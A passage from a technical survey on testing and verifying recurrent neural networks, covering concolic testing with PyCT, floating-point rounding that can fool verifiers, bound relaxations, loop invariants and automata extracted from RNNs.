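PyCT stores this as a plain number. Suppose it then queries the solver for an input that makes the first unit's pre-activation at step 1, $0.32 + 0.1x$, at least 3. The solver returns $x = 26.8$. The hidden state becomes (0.995, 0.684), and the pre-activation at step 2 rises to 2.362, but any formula built from the first run would still use 0.917.

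With $x$ as the only free value, this error does not make the program diverge from the predicted path, because the formula contains no condition on the second step. A divergence requires a second free value at a later step. Let $y$ be the first value of the second step, with a starting value of −0.8. PyCT now records the same pre-activation at step 2 as $0.997 + 0.1y$, where 0.997 includes the frozen hidden state from the first run.

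One of the queued formulas requires this expression to exceed 1 while all the conditions from the first step still hold. Those conditions allow any $x$ between about −1.17 and 0.85, so the solver may return $x = -1$ and $y = 0.1$. The formula gives a pre-activation of 1.007 for these inputs, but the network computes 0.852 because changing $x$ also changed the hidden state. The program therefore takes the branch for values of at most 1.

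The rerun corrects the constant, because the next formulas use the hidden state from the new input. But the formulas from the first run stay in the queue with the old constant, and PyCT may solve them much later.

A tester can prevent this kind of divergence by adding equations before solving a formula whose last condition concerns step $t$. These equations fix the free values of all earlier steps at their values in the run that produced the formula. In the example, fixing $x$ at 0.2 makes $0.997 + 0.1y$ correct apart from rounding. But the solver can then change only the free values at step $t$, so it cannot combine changes across several steps. Searching for such combinations requires an encoding that keeps the activations in the formula, such as the piecewise-linear functions or relaxations described earlier.

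The tester can also record how often solutions diverge from the predicted path by comparing the branches of each rerun with those in the formula and noting the first time step at which they differ. If many diverge as soon as a second group of conditions begins, the frozen state is the likely cause.

### Formula sizes and solving times

Yu and colleagues measured the average file size of the formulas and the average time the solver spent on each. The table compares the two digit networks with recurrent layers with a convolutional network for the same images. A convolutional network is a feedforward network that applies small filters across the image. This one uses ReLU and has 2,418 parameters, close to the RNN's 2,282.

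| Free pixels | RNN | LSTM | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 KB, 0.06 s | 58 KB, 0.11 s | 225 KB, 0.20 s |
| 4 | 37 KB, 0.10 s | 201 KB, 0.28 s | 339 KB, 0.30 s |
| 8 | 68 KB, 0.14 s | 333 KB, 0.43 s | 430 KB, 0.39 s |
| 16 | 117 KB, 0.21 s | 547 KB, 0.69 s | 546 KB, 0.55 s |
| 32 | 194 KB, 0.32 s | 769 KB, 0.96 s | 682 KB, 1.16 s |

The formulas leave out the recurrence, so these short times do not show that solvers handle it well. Formula sizes also suggest this omission. With one free pixel, the convolutional network's formulas are 20 times as large as the RNN's, although the two networks have almost the same number of parameters. The difference arises because the RNN's symbolic expression ends at the first tanh, while ReLU keeps the convolutional network's expression, which grows through the later layers.

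Adding pixels also affects the two networks' files differently. From one pixel to 32, the RNN's files grow 17-fold and the convolutional network's grow threefold. One pixel already spreads through several layers of the convolutional network, so further pixels mostly add terms to existing expressions. In the RNN, each newly affected row adds its own group of conditions.

The film-review network produced much larger formulas. They averaged 2,134 KB and 3.4 seconds with one free value, and 2,458 KB and 4.2 seconds with eight. One likely reason is that the printed LSTM code adds the input terms first and then the contributions of the 100 hidden units, which are plain numbers. Unless PyCT simplifies the sum, each of these additions lengthens an expression that already contains the free value. Adding the plain numbers first and the symbolic terms last would avoid this without changing the mathematics,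 though it could change the rounding.

### The twelve-hour trial on film reviews

Yu and colleagues tested PyCT on a long sequence with the film-review LSTM. One-hour attacks changed no labels, so they gave PyCT 12 hours on each of seven reviews. They repeated this with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 free values, which were individual numbers in the reviews' embedding vectors. None of the 28 attempts changed a label.

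With one free value, PyCT finished its queue within the 12-hour limit on two of the seven reviews. For each, it solved about 11,700 formulas, 32 of them satisfiable. On the other five it was still running at the limit, with an average of 24 satisfiable and 9,225 unsatisfiable formulas. The paper's text gives 117 forward passes, but its counting method and table give 191, which fits the average of 890 seconds per pass.

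For the five unfinished reviews, 25 passes at 947 seconds each come to about 6.6 hours, so more than half of the time went into running the network. The formulas did not include the free value's effect on later steps, so the empty queues on the other two reviews do not prove that the value was harmless.

With ten free values, the average pass took nearly six hours. For one review, PyCT did not complete any passes. Yu and colleagues count three passes for each of the other six reviews, but three passes of that length would take more than 17 hours. Two complete passes and an unfinished third would fit into the 12 hours. With 100 or 1,000 free values, PyCT did not complete a pass on any review, so the solver never received a formula.

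These measurements do not give a reliable rate of growth. With eight free values, PyCT found an average of 1.27 satisfiable formulas in the one-hour attacks, so at least some passes must have finished within the hour. It is unclear why ten values should take nearly six hours.

If the hidden state becomes a plain number after every step, tracking achieves nothing in steps without free values. The tester could save time by running those steps in the ordinary neural-network library and switching to the slow Python code only where a free value enters. With one free value, only one step in 500 would be slow, and the resulting conditions should be the same. This would not help a tester who keeps the state symbolic, because every step after the first free value would then need tracking.

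### Sequences without a fixed length

Unrolling requires a fixed number of steps, but many recurrent networks accept sequences of any length. The equivalence that Akintunde and colleagues prove holds for one length at a time. A tester who needs results for reviews of up to 500 words has to analyse 500 unrolled networks or pad every review to the same length, as in the film-review model. Neither approach gives results for reviews longer than 500 words.

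A failure can occur only when the input sequence is long enough. Suppose a monitoring network has the state $h_t = \max(0,\, h_{t-1} + x_t)$ with $h_0 = 0$, its inputs never exceed 0.1, and it raises an alarm when the state is greater than 3. After 28 steps the state can be at most 2.8, so an exact search over sequences of that length correctly finds no alarm. After 31 steps the state can reach 3.1, which is enough to raise the alarm.

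An LSTM can accumulate values in a similar way, because each step can add almost 1 to the cell state. If the forget gate never exceeds some value $f < 1$, the cell state stays within

$$|C_t| \le \frac{1}{1-f}$$

at every length, provided that it starts at zero. For $f = 0.9$ the limit is 10, and for $f = 0.99$ it is 100. As the forget gate approaches 1, this bound becomes useless, and a long sequence may drive the cell into a range that no short test has reached.

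A concolic tool can treat the sequence length as another input. The outer loop of the rewritten network then checks at each step whether the sequence has ended, and the tool can negate that condition to look for a longer or shorter sequence. The tester has to supply initial values for any added steps. The tester must also set a maximum length, because otherwise the search could keep trying longer sequences forever.

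Testing up to that maximum can still find failures. To rule out failures at every length, a verifier needs an argument about a single step that holds however many times the network repeats it. This argument usually uses an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains the starting state and that the network cannot leave on any permitted input.

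## Reconciling the solver's arithmetic with floating-point execution

The solver computes exactly, but the network rounds after every operation, so a formula that is correct for exact numbers can still predict the wrong branch of the program. A 64-bit floating-point number holds 53 significant binary digits (about 16 decimal digits), and a 32-bit number holds 24 (about seven).

### Rounding and the order of a sum

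With floating-point numbers, the result of a sum depends on the order of its terms. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, illustrate this with three terms. Just above $2^{53}$, 64-bit arithmetic can represent only even whole numbers, so $2^{53} + 1$ rounds back to $2^{53}$. As a result,

$$(2^{53} + 1) - 2^{53} = 0, \qquad (2^{53} - 2^{53}) + 1 = 1.$$

In 32-bit arithmetic the same thing happens at $2^{24}$.

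A recurrent layer sums dozens of terms for each unit, and the trained weights do not determine the order of addition. Yu and colleagues' Python loops start with the hidden state and add one term at a time, while a machine-learning library's compiled code may split the sum into parts and add them in parallel.

The order of additions can depend on how many inputs the library processes together. Szász and colleagues added a sum to a digit classifier so that its predictions change if the sum's result changes. In PyTorch on a graphics processor, the classifier was 0.11% accurate on single images and 98.11% on batches of ten. Ordinary networks contain no such sum, and a different order usually changes only the last few digits of a result.

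### How recurrence carries errors forward

In a recurrent network, those last digits become part of the next step's input. Take a single tanh unit with recurrent weight $w$, and let $r$ be the largest new rounding error that one step can add. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so tanh does not enlarge an error, and the error $e_t$ in the hidden state satisfies

$$|e_t| \le |w|\,|e_{t-1}| + r.$$

For $w = 0.9$, the total error is at most $10r$ for a sequence of any length. For $w = 1.2$, the bound grows to about $819r$ after 28 steps. The actual error is usually much smaller, because tanh flattens quickly away from zero.

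With a forget gate of 0.99, an LSTM retains more than a third of an error in its cell state after 100 steps. Such errors affect the test only when a pre-activation lies almost exactly on a branch threshold or two class scores are almost equal. Solvers often return inputs like these because many of their solutions lie on the boundary of a condition.

### The rounding residue in the two-step example

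Yu and colleagues rerun the two-step example at the solver's exact root, $x = -10.28$, and list a tanh output of 2.22, which is impossible. Rounding probably explains this value. An output of 2.22 would give class 0 a probability of 0.919, but the printed probability is 0.552.

The program computes $\tanh(0)$ as $(1 - 1)/(1 + 1) = 0$, so if the true output was $2.22 \times 10^{-16}$, the first pre-activation, $u = 1.028 + 0.1x$, cannot have been exactly zero. In the walk-through, however, $u$ is 0 and the program takes the branch for zero.

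Working through the published loop in 64-bit arithmetic with the printed weights supports this reading. The loop returns $u \approx 1.67 \times 10^{-16}$. About $1.2 \times 10^{-16}$ of that comes from the first step, whose hidden values are already slightly too large. $e^u$ rounds to $1 + 2.22 \times 10^{-16}$, the smallest 64-bit number above 1. The function computes $e^{-u}$ as the reciprocal, $1 - 2.22 \times 10^{-16}$, so tanh comes out as $2.22 \times 10^{-16}$, which matches the printed digits.

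The test `u == 0` is therefore false, and the program diverges from the path the solver predicted, taking the branches for a small positive number as it did on the first run. The strict assertion in the exponential function would fail here, as it does at exactly 0, but the walk-through uses a looser version that lets the program continue.

No other value of $x$ makes $u$ zero either. The 64-bit numbers on either side of −10.28 give $u \approx -5.6 \times 10^{-17}$ and $u \approx 3.9 \times 10^{-16}$. Rounding never reverses the order of results here, so $u$ cannot decrease as $x$ increases, and it is never exactly zero. The formula $u = 0$ has a solution in exact arithmetic, but no input to the program reaches the branch.

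A tool that keeps no record of the conditions it has tried could get stuck here. The rerun would record $u \neq 0$, the tool would negate it, and the solver would return −10.28 again. Exact equality tests are poor targets in floating-point code. In PyCT's activation functions, the tester can delete the test for zero or replace it with a check for a small interval such as $|u| \le 10^{-6}$.

Inequalities cause less trouble. The next formula in the queue requires $u \ge 3$, and its boundary solution is $x = 19.72$. The rounding errors happen to cancel there, so the loop returns exactly 3 and the program takes the predicted branch.

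### Safety margins and reruns

A safety margin makes a solution less sensitive to rounding. Instead of $u \ge 3$, the tester requires $u \ge 3 + m$ with a small positive $m$. For a label flip, the condition becomes $s_k(x) \ge s_c(x) + m$, where $c$ is the original class and $k$ is the new one. To choose $m$, the tester can run the 64-bit Python network and the 32-bit library network on the same sequences and take several times the largest difference between their scores. The margin reduces wasted reruns, but it excludes real flips in which the new class leads by less than $m$.

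With or without a margin, the tester has to run every candidate on the original network, as Hong and colleagues do. Two classes with nearly equal scores may swap order between the rewritten Python code and the library version, so rerunning the Python code is not enough. The rerun should also use the number format, hardware and batch size of the system under test.

The tester should store the input exactly as the network received it. The solver's answer of −10.28 is the fraction −257/25, which has no exact binary form. The nearest 32-bit floating-point number is about $2.7 \times 10^{-7}$ away, which is far more than the residue in the example.

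A rerun can also indicate why a solution diverged. If the pre-activation misses its threshold by around $10^{-15}$ in 64-bit arithmetic, rounding is the likely cause. If the difference appears in the first few decimal places, the tool more likely replaced a hidden state with a constant.

### Failures that a rerun cannot find

A rerun cannot reveal a failure if the solver never produced an input for it. Suppose a program computes $s = (x + 2^{53}) - 2^{53}$ in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic and changes the label when $s = 0$. If the budget limits $x$ to between 0.5 and 1, rounding makes $s = 0$ for every permitted input, so the label always changes. In exact arithmetic, however, $s$ equals $x$ and is never 0, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and there is no input to rerun.

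Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found failures of this kind in trained networks. They used two small convolutional networks, one for digits and one for colour photographs, and a verifier called MIPVerify. From each dataset they took 32 images that the verifier had declared robust, and attacked them in three steps:

1. Darken the image until the verifier can only just prove that no permitted change flips the label.
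2. Use the verifier to find the permitted image on which the original class has almost the smallest lead.
3. Add random changes of at most $2 \times 10^{-7}$ to small patches of that image, keeping those that reduce the lead, until the real network changes its label.

They repeated the attack on five PyTorch implementations of the same convolution, for 320 cases in total. In 82 of them, they found an adversarial image that the verifier had ruled out. The Winograd algorithm, which computes convolutions quickly but with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82. In 18 cases, the image from the second step had a different label before any random search.

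The attack needs inputs extremely close to a decision boundary, so few ordinary test images would be affected. A concolic tester can still use the third step. When a label-flip formula is unsatisfiable, the tester can loosen the condition to $s_k(x) \ge s_c(x) - m$, ask the solver for a solution and run the network on many tiny variations of it. This may recover a flip caused by rounding, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

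Jia and Rinard argue that a safety margin does not make a verifier's result a guarantee. Even if the verifier proves robustness for changes of up to 0.1 and claims it only up to 0.09999, whoever supplies the network can enlarge a tiny difference. Jia and Rinard built a network whose final layer multiplies its scores by $10^7$ and clips them to between −2 and 2, which turns a rounding error into a normal-looking change of score.

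### Attacks on verifiers

In 2021 Zombori and colleagues built a network to exploit numerical errors in the verifier. When Szász and colleagues tested eight verifier configurations on it, three gave wrong results. All three used optimisation software as well as computing bounds. Verifiers that only compute upper and lower bounds, layer by layer, can avoid such errors by rounding every bound outwards.

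Szász and colleagues then showed that bounds computed with outward rounding always contain the exact result but may not contain the result of a network that adds its terms in a different order. One of their hidden sums has 512 ones followed by $2^{53}$ and $-2^{53}$. Adding from left to right gives 512. If $2^{53}$ comes first, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0, which triggers wrong predictions.

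They tested ten verifier configurations on the first 100 images of a digit test set. All ten missed both this sum and another that detects whether the network runs in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. The configurations caught the easiest of the three order-dependent sums every time, because adding its terms in the usual order already gives bounds that include the bad result.

Szász and colleagues tried eight combinations of library, processor and batch size, and none triggered the 512-term sum. They argue that a verifier should find it anyway, since nobody can easily list every order of operations a complex system might use. This argument is reasonable when the network comes from an untrusted supplier. Jia and Rinard used ordinary trained weights, so their results are more relevant to a tester's own network.

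If the system always adds in the same known order, bounds computed in that order and with the same precision and rounding rules are valid for it. The rewritten Python network adds in a known order because its loops specify every operation in sequence. A proof about the loops would not automatically apply to the library version.

### Solving floating-point formulas

SMT solvers can also handle floating-point arithmetic directly. Their floating-point theory gives each operation a number format and a rounding rule, and the formula preserves the order of operations. A solver using it would correctly report that no 64-bit $x$ makes the loop return $u = 0$. According to Jia and Rinard, SMT-based neural network verifiers at the time did not use this theory because it was too slow.

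The usual approach translates each operation into logic on individual bits, which makes the formula very large. In the digit RNN, a free pixel in the first row affects 27,680 multiplications. Multiplying two 53-digit binary numbers by the school method takes 2,809 one-bit products, so the formula needs about 78 million of them for the multiplications alone. One factor is always a known weight, so the solver can discard perhaps half. The standard theory also has no exponential function, so the tester has to supply one as a sequence of basic operations.

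Search-based solving avoids this translation by turning the formula into a function that measures how far an input is from satisfying it. For $u = 0$ the distance can be $|u|$, and for $s_k > s_c$ it can be the amount by which $s_k$ falls short. An optimiser runs the actual floating-point code repeatedly to reduce the distance, so rounding and tanh need no encoding. If the distance reaches zero, the input satisfies the formula as the program computes it. However, the method can't prove that no solution exists. In the two-step example, it would reduce $|u|$ to about $5.6 \times 10^{-17}$ and keep searching.

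### Verifying network code

Software verifiers, which look for failures in ordinary C programs, can analyze floating-point code as written. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight of them on 912 small programs with known correct verdicts. The programs contained mathematical functions, activation functions, layers or whole networks. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, an incorrect one on 3%, and none on the rest.

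One program tests SoftSign, $x/(1 + |x|)$, a substitute for a sigmoid that takes less compute. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as $x$ increases, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at $x = 15$ to about 0.93749994 at $x = 15.0000029$.

Functions such as the exponential also cause difficulty because the C standard leaves their exact results to each implementation. Manino and colleagues therefore gave the verifiers code for these functions from two mathematical libraries, but the verification results barely improved. They conclude that the tools cannot reliably check more than one layer at a time. This limit matters for RNNs because unrolling one over 28 steps produces 28 recurrent layers.

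The benchmark includes 80 properties of recurrent networks, all of them Hopfield networks. A Hopfield network stores a pattern and restores it from a damaged copy. Manino and colleagues use the recurrence

$$y_{t+1} = \sigma(U y_t + x_t),$$

where $\sigma$ is SoftSign or tanh and every entry of $U$ is 1. The state starts at zero, and the input $x_t$ is nonzero only at the first step. The stored pattern consists entirely of ones. The networks have between 4 and 64 units and run for up to four steps.

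With four units, one input entry can take any value between −1 and 1, and the other three are 1. Suppose the free entry is −1 and the activation is SoftSign. After one step the state is (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Its entries add to 1, so after the second step every entry is 0.5, including the one that was negative. After four steps every entry is about 0.727. If the free entry starts at 1, the final value is about 0.744, and every other starting value should give a result between these two.

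Manino and colleagues derive the correct answers from these two extreme runs. This assumes that a larger input never produces a smaller output, but in their own SoftSign example the output falls by about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ as the input increases. An answer could therefore be wrong if a property's limit lies that close to one of the extreme results.

These networks are much simpler than a trained LSTM, with no gates and no new input after the first step. But the tools may improve, since several did much better in 2024 after an earlier version of the benchmark appeared, and the current version is part of the annual software verification competition.

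### Exact alternatives for small cases

For some of the simpler programs, Manino and colleagues found the correct answers by running the code on every possible 32-bit input. A tester can do the same when only one value is free. There are about 1.07 billion 32-bit numbers from 0 to 1, so a machine that runs a million inputs per second would take about 18 minutes to test them all. The result is exact for that network on that system if repeated runs give the same outputs. Two free values would give more than $10^{18}$ combinations.

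A tester who can change the network can remove the rounding errors. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes, with steps coarse enough that rounding a result to the nearest permitted value removes any error. For instance, if both are multiples of 1/128, every product is a multiple of $2^{-14}$. A 32-bit floating-point number can store all such multiples up to 1,024 exactly, so a sum that stays below that limit has the same value whatever order its terms are added in.

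In a recurrent network, the tester would have to round the output of tanh to a multiple of 1/128 at every step, for example with a lookup table. Small errors could then no longer build up in the hidden state, and the solver's exact arithmetic would match the program's sums. The results would apply only to the modified network, so the tester would have to measure that network's accuracy again and deploy it in place of the original.

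## Reducing the problem with relaxations, invariants and automata

An unrolled LSTM can give a solver thousands of sigmoids and tanhs, but many questions about the network can be answered with less detail. A verifier can bound each activation between straight lines (a relaxation), or bound the hidden state by a rule that holds at every step (an invariant). Both methods can prove that no input within set limits makes the network fail. A tester can instead replace the network with a small automaton, search the automaton for inputs that change the label, and check those inputs on the network.

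### Bounds carried through time

A verifier can enclose one tanh or sigmoid between two lines on a given interval. To bound the output of a recurrent network, it has to chain such lines across all the time steps, which Lin and Hong do in two passes.

1. The forward pass starts from the perturbation budget and computes an interval for every pre-activation, one time step after another.
2. The backward pass starts from a class score, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden values. For an upper bound, it replaces each activation by its upper line where the weight is positive and by its lower line where the weight is negative. The result is linear in the last pre-activations, which are weighted sums of the last input and the previous hidden state. The pass repeats the replacement one step earlier, and so on, until only the inputs remain.

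The largest value of a linear function over the budget is easy to compute. If the input vector at each step may move by a Euclidean distance of at most $\varepsilon$, each step adds $\varepsilon$ times the length of its coefficient vector to the upper bound. For the coefficients (3, 4), the length is 5, so $\varepsilon = 0.05$ adds 0.25. The lower bound is computed the same way, with subtraction in place of addition. If the lower bound for the original class is greater than the upper bound for every other class, no permitted input changes the label.

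Bounding each unit with lines works better than using intervals because the lines preserve the dependence on shared inputs. Suppose two units both compute $\tanh(x)$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, and a score subtracts one from the other. The true difference is always 0, but separate intervals for the two values would allow a difference of up to 1.52. If both units are instead bounded by the lines $0.816x \pm 0.055$, the terms in $x$ cancel and the bound on the difference is 0.11.

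The remaining error accumulates over time. Take the one-unit network $h_t = \tanh(w h_{t-1} + x_t)$ and assume that every pre-activation lies between −1 and 1, so the same two lines apply at each step. Let $G_t$ be the distance between the upper and lower bounds on $h_t$ for a given input sequence. Then

$$G_t = 0.816\,|w|\,G_{t-1} + 0.11.$$

For $w = 1$, the distance is 0.11 after one step, 0.20 after two and 0.27 after three, and it approaches 0.6. For $w = 1.2$, it reaches about 2.3 after 28 steps, which is wider than the range of tanh. Inputs between −0.08 and 0.08 keep the pre-activations of this network between −1 and 1, so the wide bound comes entirely from the relaxation.

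*POPQORN* (2019) introduced this kind of guarantee for simple RNNs, LSTMs and GRUs (gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM). Lin and Hong take their bounds from it. In *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), Ryou, Chen and colleagues presented Prover, a verifier that finds bounding planes for the recurrent updates by sampling and optimisation. For each unit, it then uses gradient descent to find the combination of several such bounds that best suits the property. They applied it to speech classifiers, including the audio preprocessing. Another robustness verifier, Cert-RNN, followed in 2021.

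### Splitting intervals

When the bounds are too loose to prove robustness, Lin and Hong choose one unit whose pre-activation interval contains zero, split the interval there, and recompute the later bounds for each part. The original input is robust if the new bounds prove robustness for both parts.

For ReLU, the split removes the unit's relaxation error completely. On the interval from −1 to 2, Lin and Hong's two lines are 0.67 apart. After the split, the unit's output is exactly 0 on the left part and its pre-activation on the right.

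Splitting tightens the bounds on a tanh unit but doesn't make them exact, because the function is still curved on each part. On the same interval, the closest pair of parallel lines that bound it is about $0.582v \pm 0.2$. The table compares two places to split the interval. The area is the distance between the lines times the width of each part, summed over the parts.

| Split | Parts | Distance between the lines | Total area |
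|---|---|---|---|
| None | [−1, 2] | 0.40 | 1.2 |
| At 0 | [−1, 0] and [0, 2] | 0.08 and 0.28 | 0.65 |
| At 1 | [−1, 1] and [1, 2] | 0.11 and 0.04 | 0.26 |

Splitting at 1 is much better here because it separates the nearly straight middle of the curve from its flattening end. For smooth activations, Lin and Hong describe a rule that takes more computation and searches for the split with the smallest area. They applied this rule to LSTMs.

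Their worked example shows how one split can decide a case. The bounds guarantee a score of at least 0.18 for the original class but allow another class up to 0.21, so the proof fails. One unit at the first step has a pre-activation between −0.04 and 0.09. Splitting this range in two changes the bounds to 0.23 against 0.19 in one part and 0.27 against 0.17 in the other, so the proof succeeds in both. The numbers are invented and make sense only for ReLU, whose bounding lines are 0.028 apart on this interval. Tanh differs from a straight line by less than 0.0003 there, so splitting a tanh unit would change almost nothing.

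Splitting every such unit is impossible because each split can double the number of cases. Lin and Hong rank the candidates by SHAP value, keep the top five and split them in order of time, since a tighter bound at an early step improves the bounds at all later steps. They allow at most 31 splits, the number in a complete five-level tree.

They tested simple RNNs on CIFAR10 photographs, cut into sequences of 8 to 32 steps, and on the pen strokes of handwritten digits, with 30 to 45 steps. For each of 50 inputs, they raised $\varepsilon$ from 0.005 in steps of 0.001 until the plain bounds failed, then tried splitting at that value. The table gives the number of inputs for which splitting succeeded, out of those for which the plain bounds had failed.

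| Data and steps | ReLU, 16 units | ReLU, 64 units | Tanh, 16 units | Tanh, 64 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, 8 | 24 of 43 | 32 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| CIFAR10, 32 | 18 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 16 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Strokes, 30 | 20 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Strokes, 45 | 5 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 16 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

A success in this table may mean that the proven radius grew by only 0.001. The method helps less on long sequences, where five units account for a small share of the total error. The LSTM tests used digit images with at most seven steps. With 16 units and seven steps, splitting succeeded on 8 of 50 images. The digit LSTM of Yu and colleagues has four times as many steps.

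Lin and Hong plot their running times without stating them in seconds. Splitting always took longer than the plain bounds, and the extra time was greater for tanh, because the verifier has to recompute the lines in every part. Computing the SHAP values takes longer for longer sequences, but the verifier does it only once per input and spends most of its time checking the parts.

If the bounds still fail to prove robustness after the last permitted split, the verifier returns "unknown". The input may or may not be robust, and the tester has no failing example to run.

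### Invariants that replace the loop

Even with relaxations, the verifier has to process every time step. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) avoids this by analysing a single step whose number is unknown. The running example is to check whether the output of the network $h_t = \max(0,\, h_{t-1} + x_t)$, with inputs between −3 and 3, can reach 16 within five steps.

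Their method replaces the stored value $h_{t-1}$ by an ordinary input $m$ and adds the step number $t$ as another input. An invariant limits $m$, in this case to $m \le 3(t-1)$. The query for the solver is then

$$-3 \le x \le 3 \;\wedge\; 1 \le t \le 5 \;\wedge\; m \le 3(t-1) \;\wedge\; \max(0,\, m + x) \ge 16.$$

At $t = 5$, the stored value is at most 12 and the output is at most 15, so the query is unsatisfiable and the output can't reach 16. Checking $t = 500$ instead changes one number in the query, whereas unrolling would add 495 copies of the cell.

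The proof depends on the invariant being true, which a second query checks. At the first step $m$ is 0, so the invariant holds there. The solver then assumes $m \le 3(t-1)$ and looks for an input that makes the new state greater than $3t$. The new state is at most $3(t-1) + 3 = 3t$, so no such input exists and the invariant holds at every step.

To find an invariant automatically, the tool RnnVerify tries limits of the form $\alpha(t-1)$. If the second query fails, the limit is too tight and the tool raises $\alpha$. If the limit is valid but does not prove the property, the tool lowers $\alpha$. With several units in a layer, the limits depend on each other. Suppose the first unit computes $\max(0,\, m_1 + m_2 - x)$ and has the limit $8(t-1)$, which holds as long as $m_2$ is 0. If the second unit needs a limit of $3(t-1)$, the first can reach $16 + 6 + 3 = 25$ at step 3, above its limit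 of 24. RnnVerify therefore uses a mixed-integer linear program to choose the starting limits for a whole layer at once. The program contains a constraint for every time step, but it covers only one layer, and Jacoby and colleagues report that solving it was never the bottleneck.

On a small speaker-recognition network with a sequence of 180 steps, RnnVerify took 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify, the unrolling tool of Akintunde and colleagues, had not finished after 24 hours. On six larger networks, each with about 220 neurons, at most a few of which had memory, RnnVerify proved 1,919 of 2,850 robustness queries, with a median time of 5.4 seconds. The other 931 were inconclusive.

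These queries were easier than verifying real speech would be. Each original input repeated the same 40 numbers at every step, and each query tested only whether the second-ranked speaker could overtake the first, not whether any of the other 18 could. The success rate also fell for longer sequences, because the limits grow with $t$ while the real states usually do not.

Jacoby and colleagues implemented the method for simple RNNs with ReLU and left LSTMs and GRUs to future work. A constant limit can work for tanh, but one that grows with time would be useless because tanh never exceeds 1. Take $h_t = \tanh(0.5h_{t-1} + x_t)$ with $h_0 = 0$ and inputs between −0.1 and 0.1. If the old state lies between −0.2 and 0.2, the new pre-activation is at most 0.2 in absolute value, and $\tanh(0.2)$ is about 0.197. The state therefore stays between −0.2 and 0.2 for sequences of any length. The limit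 of $1/(1-f)$ on an LSTM's cell state, where $f$ is the largest value of the forget gate, is an invariant of the same type.

Jacoby and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues' work on RNNs for cognitive tasks as another use of invariants. The invariant in that work is a polytope, a region with flat sides, which can also describe relations between the units' values.

### A finite map of the hidden states

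DeepStellar reduces the hidden state to a limited number of regions. Du, Xie and colleagues, in *A Quantitative Analysis Framework for Recurrent Neural Network*, describe how it builds this map from the training data:

1. Run the network on training sequences and record the hidden state after every step.
2. Apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the recorded states differ most, and keep the first $k$ of them.
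3. Divide each direction into $m$ equal intervals. With $k = 3$ and $m = 10$, this gives 1,000 cells.
4. Count how often the network moves from one cell to another. If 30 of 100 recorded moves out of cell A lead to cell B, that transition has a probability of 0.3.

The result is a Markov chain, in which the next cell depends only on the current one. The method can handle large networks because the second step discards most directions. Du and colleagues applied it to a speech recogniser whose state contains 4,096 numbers.

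DeepStellar generates tests by mutation, without a solver. It changes an existing input slightly, in ways that should not alter the correct label. It keeps any mutant that the network misclassifies and adds the others to its queue if they reach a new cell or transition. On an LSTM for digits, a search for new cells found 87,596 distinct adversarial inputs, compared with 2,219 for random mutation. On a GRU, the search found 69,777 and random mutation found 19,738.

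Higher coverage does not fully explain this advantage. A search for new transitions covered 96% of them in the LSTM, while the search for new cells covered only 53%. Yet the transition search found 41,614 adversarial inputs, fewer than half as many as the cell search.

The map can't rule out a failure, because it contains only the transitions that the training sequences made. *DeepCruiser* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2018), which describes an earlier version of the tool, states that its model over-approximates the observed runs of the network, which is much weaker than covering all possible runs. An input outside the training data can make a transition that the map lacks. The map can also contain routes that no input follows. If one sequence goes from cell A to B and another from B to C, the map has a route from A to C, although the two sequences may have passed through different points of B.

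### Automata as surrogates

An automaton can also replace the network as a classifier. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) learns such automata by querying a trained RNN for the labels of chosen sequences. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) builds on this to search for failures. One of its examples is a network that should recognise valid XML documents, where every opening tag needs a later closing tag. The algorithm learns a provisional automaton and looks for a sequence that the automaton accepts but the rule forbids. If the network also accepts the sequence, the tester has found a real failure. If the network rejects it, the algorithm uses the sequence to correct the automaton.

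In the reported experiments, this method found failures faster than random sampling or learning the whole automaton first. A loop in the automaton can also extend one failing input into a family of longer ones. But these automata read symbols from a finite list, so a tester would have to round values such as pixel intensities or prices to a few levels.

A register automaton avoids the rounding. It has a finite number of states and a few registers that store input values for comparison with later ones. For example, an automaton that recognises strictly increasing sequences stores the previous value in a single register and rejects as soon as a new value is not larger. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) learns such automata from LSTMs and transformers with a tool called RAExc. RAExc uses the network only to label sequences,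 so the network's size and activation functions do not matter.

RAExc begins with 738 labelled sequences and improves an automaton by randomly changing its transitions and accepting states. It then draws 600 new sequences and rejects the automaton if its labels differ from the network's on more than 30 of them. For each sequence on which the labels match, RAExc searches the automaton for a nearby sequence with a different label.

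This search is exact and fast because it only has to consider a finite set of values. For example, the input (1, 4, 6) satisfies the rule for strictly increasing sequences. If only the last value may change, the nearest input that breaks the rule is (1, 4, 4), at a distance of 2. Lowering the last value to 4.5 would not break the rule, and lowering it to 3 would be a larger change than necessary. In general, the smallest changes that alter the label move values to numbers that already occur in the sequence or the automaton, or to points just beside them. The tool builds a graph whose nodes combine a position, a state and the register contents, and whose edges are weighted by the distance each change adds. The shortest path to a different label gives the nearest sequence with that label. The graph grows exponentially with the number of registers, but the automata in the main experiments had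 only one or two.

The new sequence can have a different length from the original, which fixed-length verifiers do not allow. One of the distances RAExc supports, dynamic time warping, compares sequences after stretching them in time, so repeating a value does not increase the distance.

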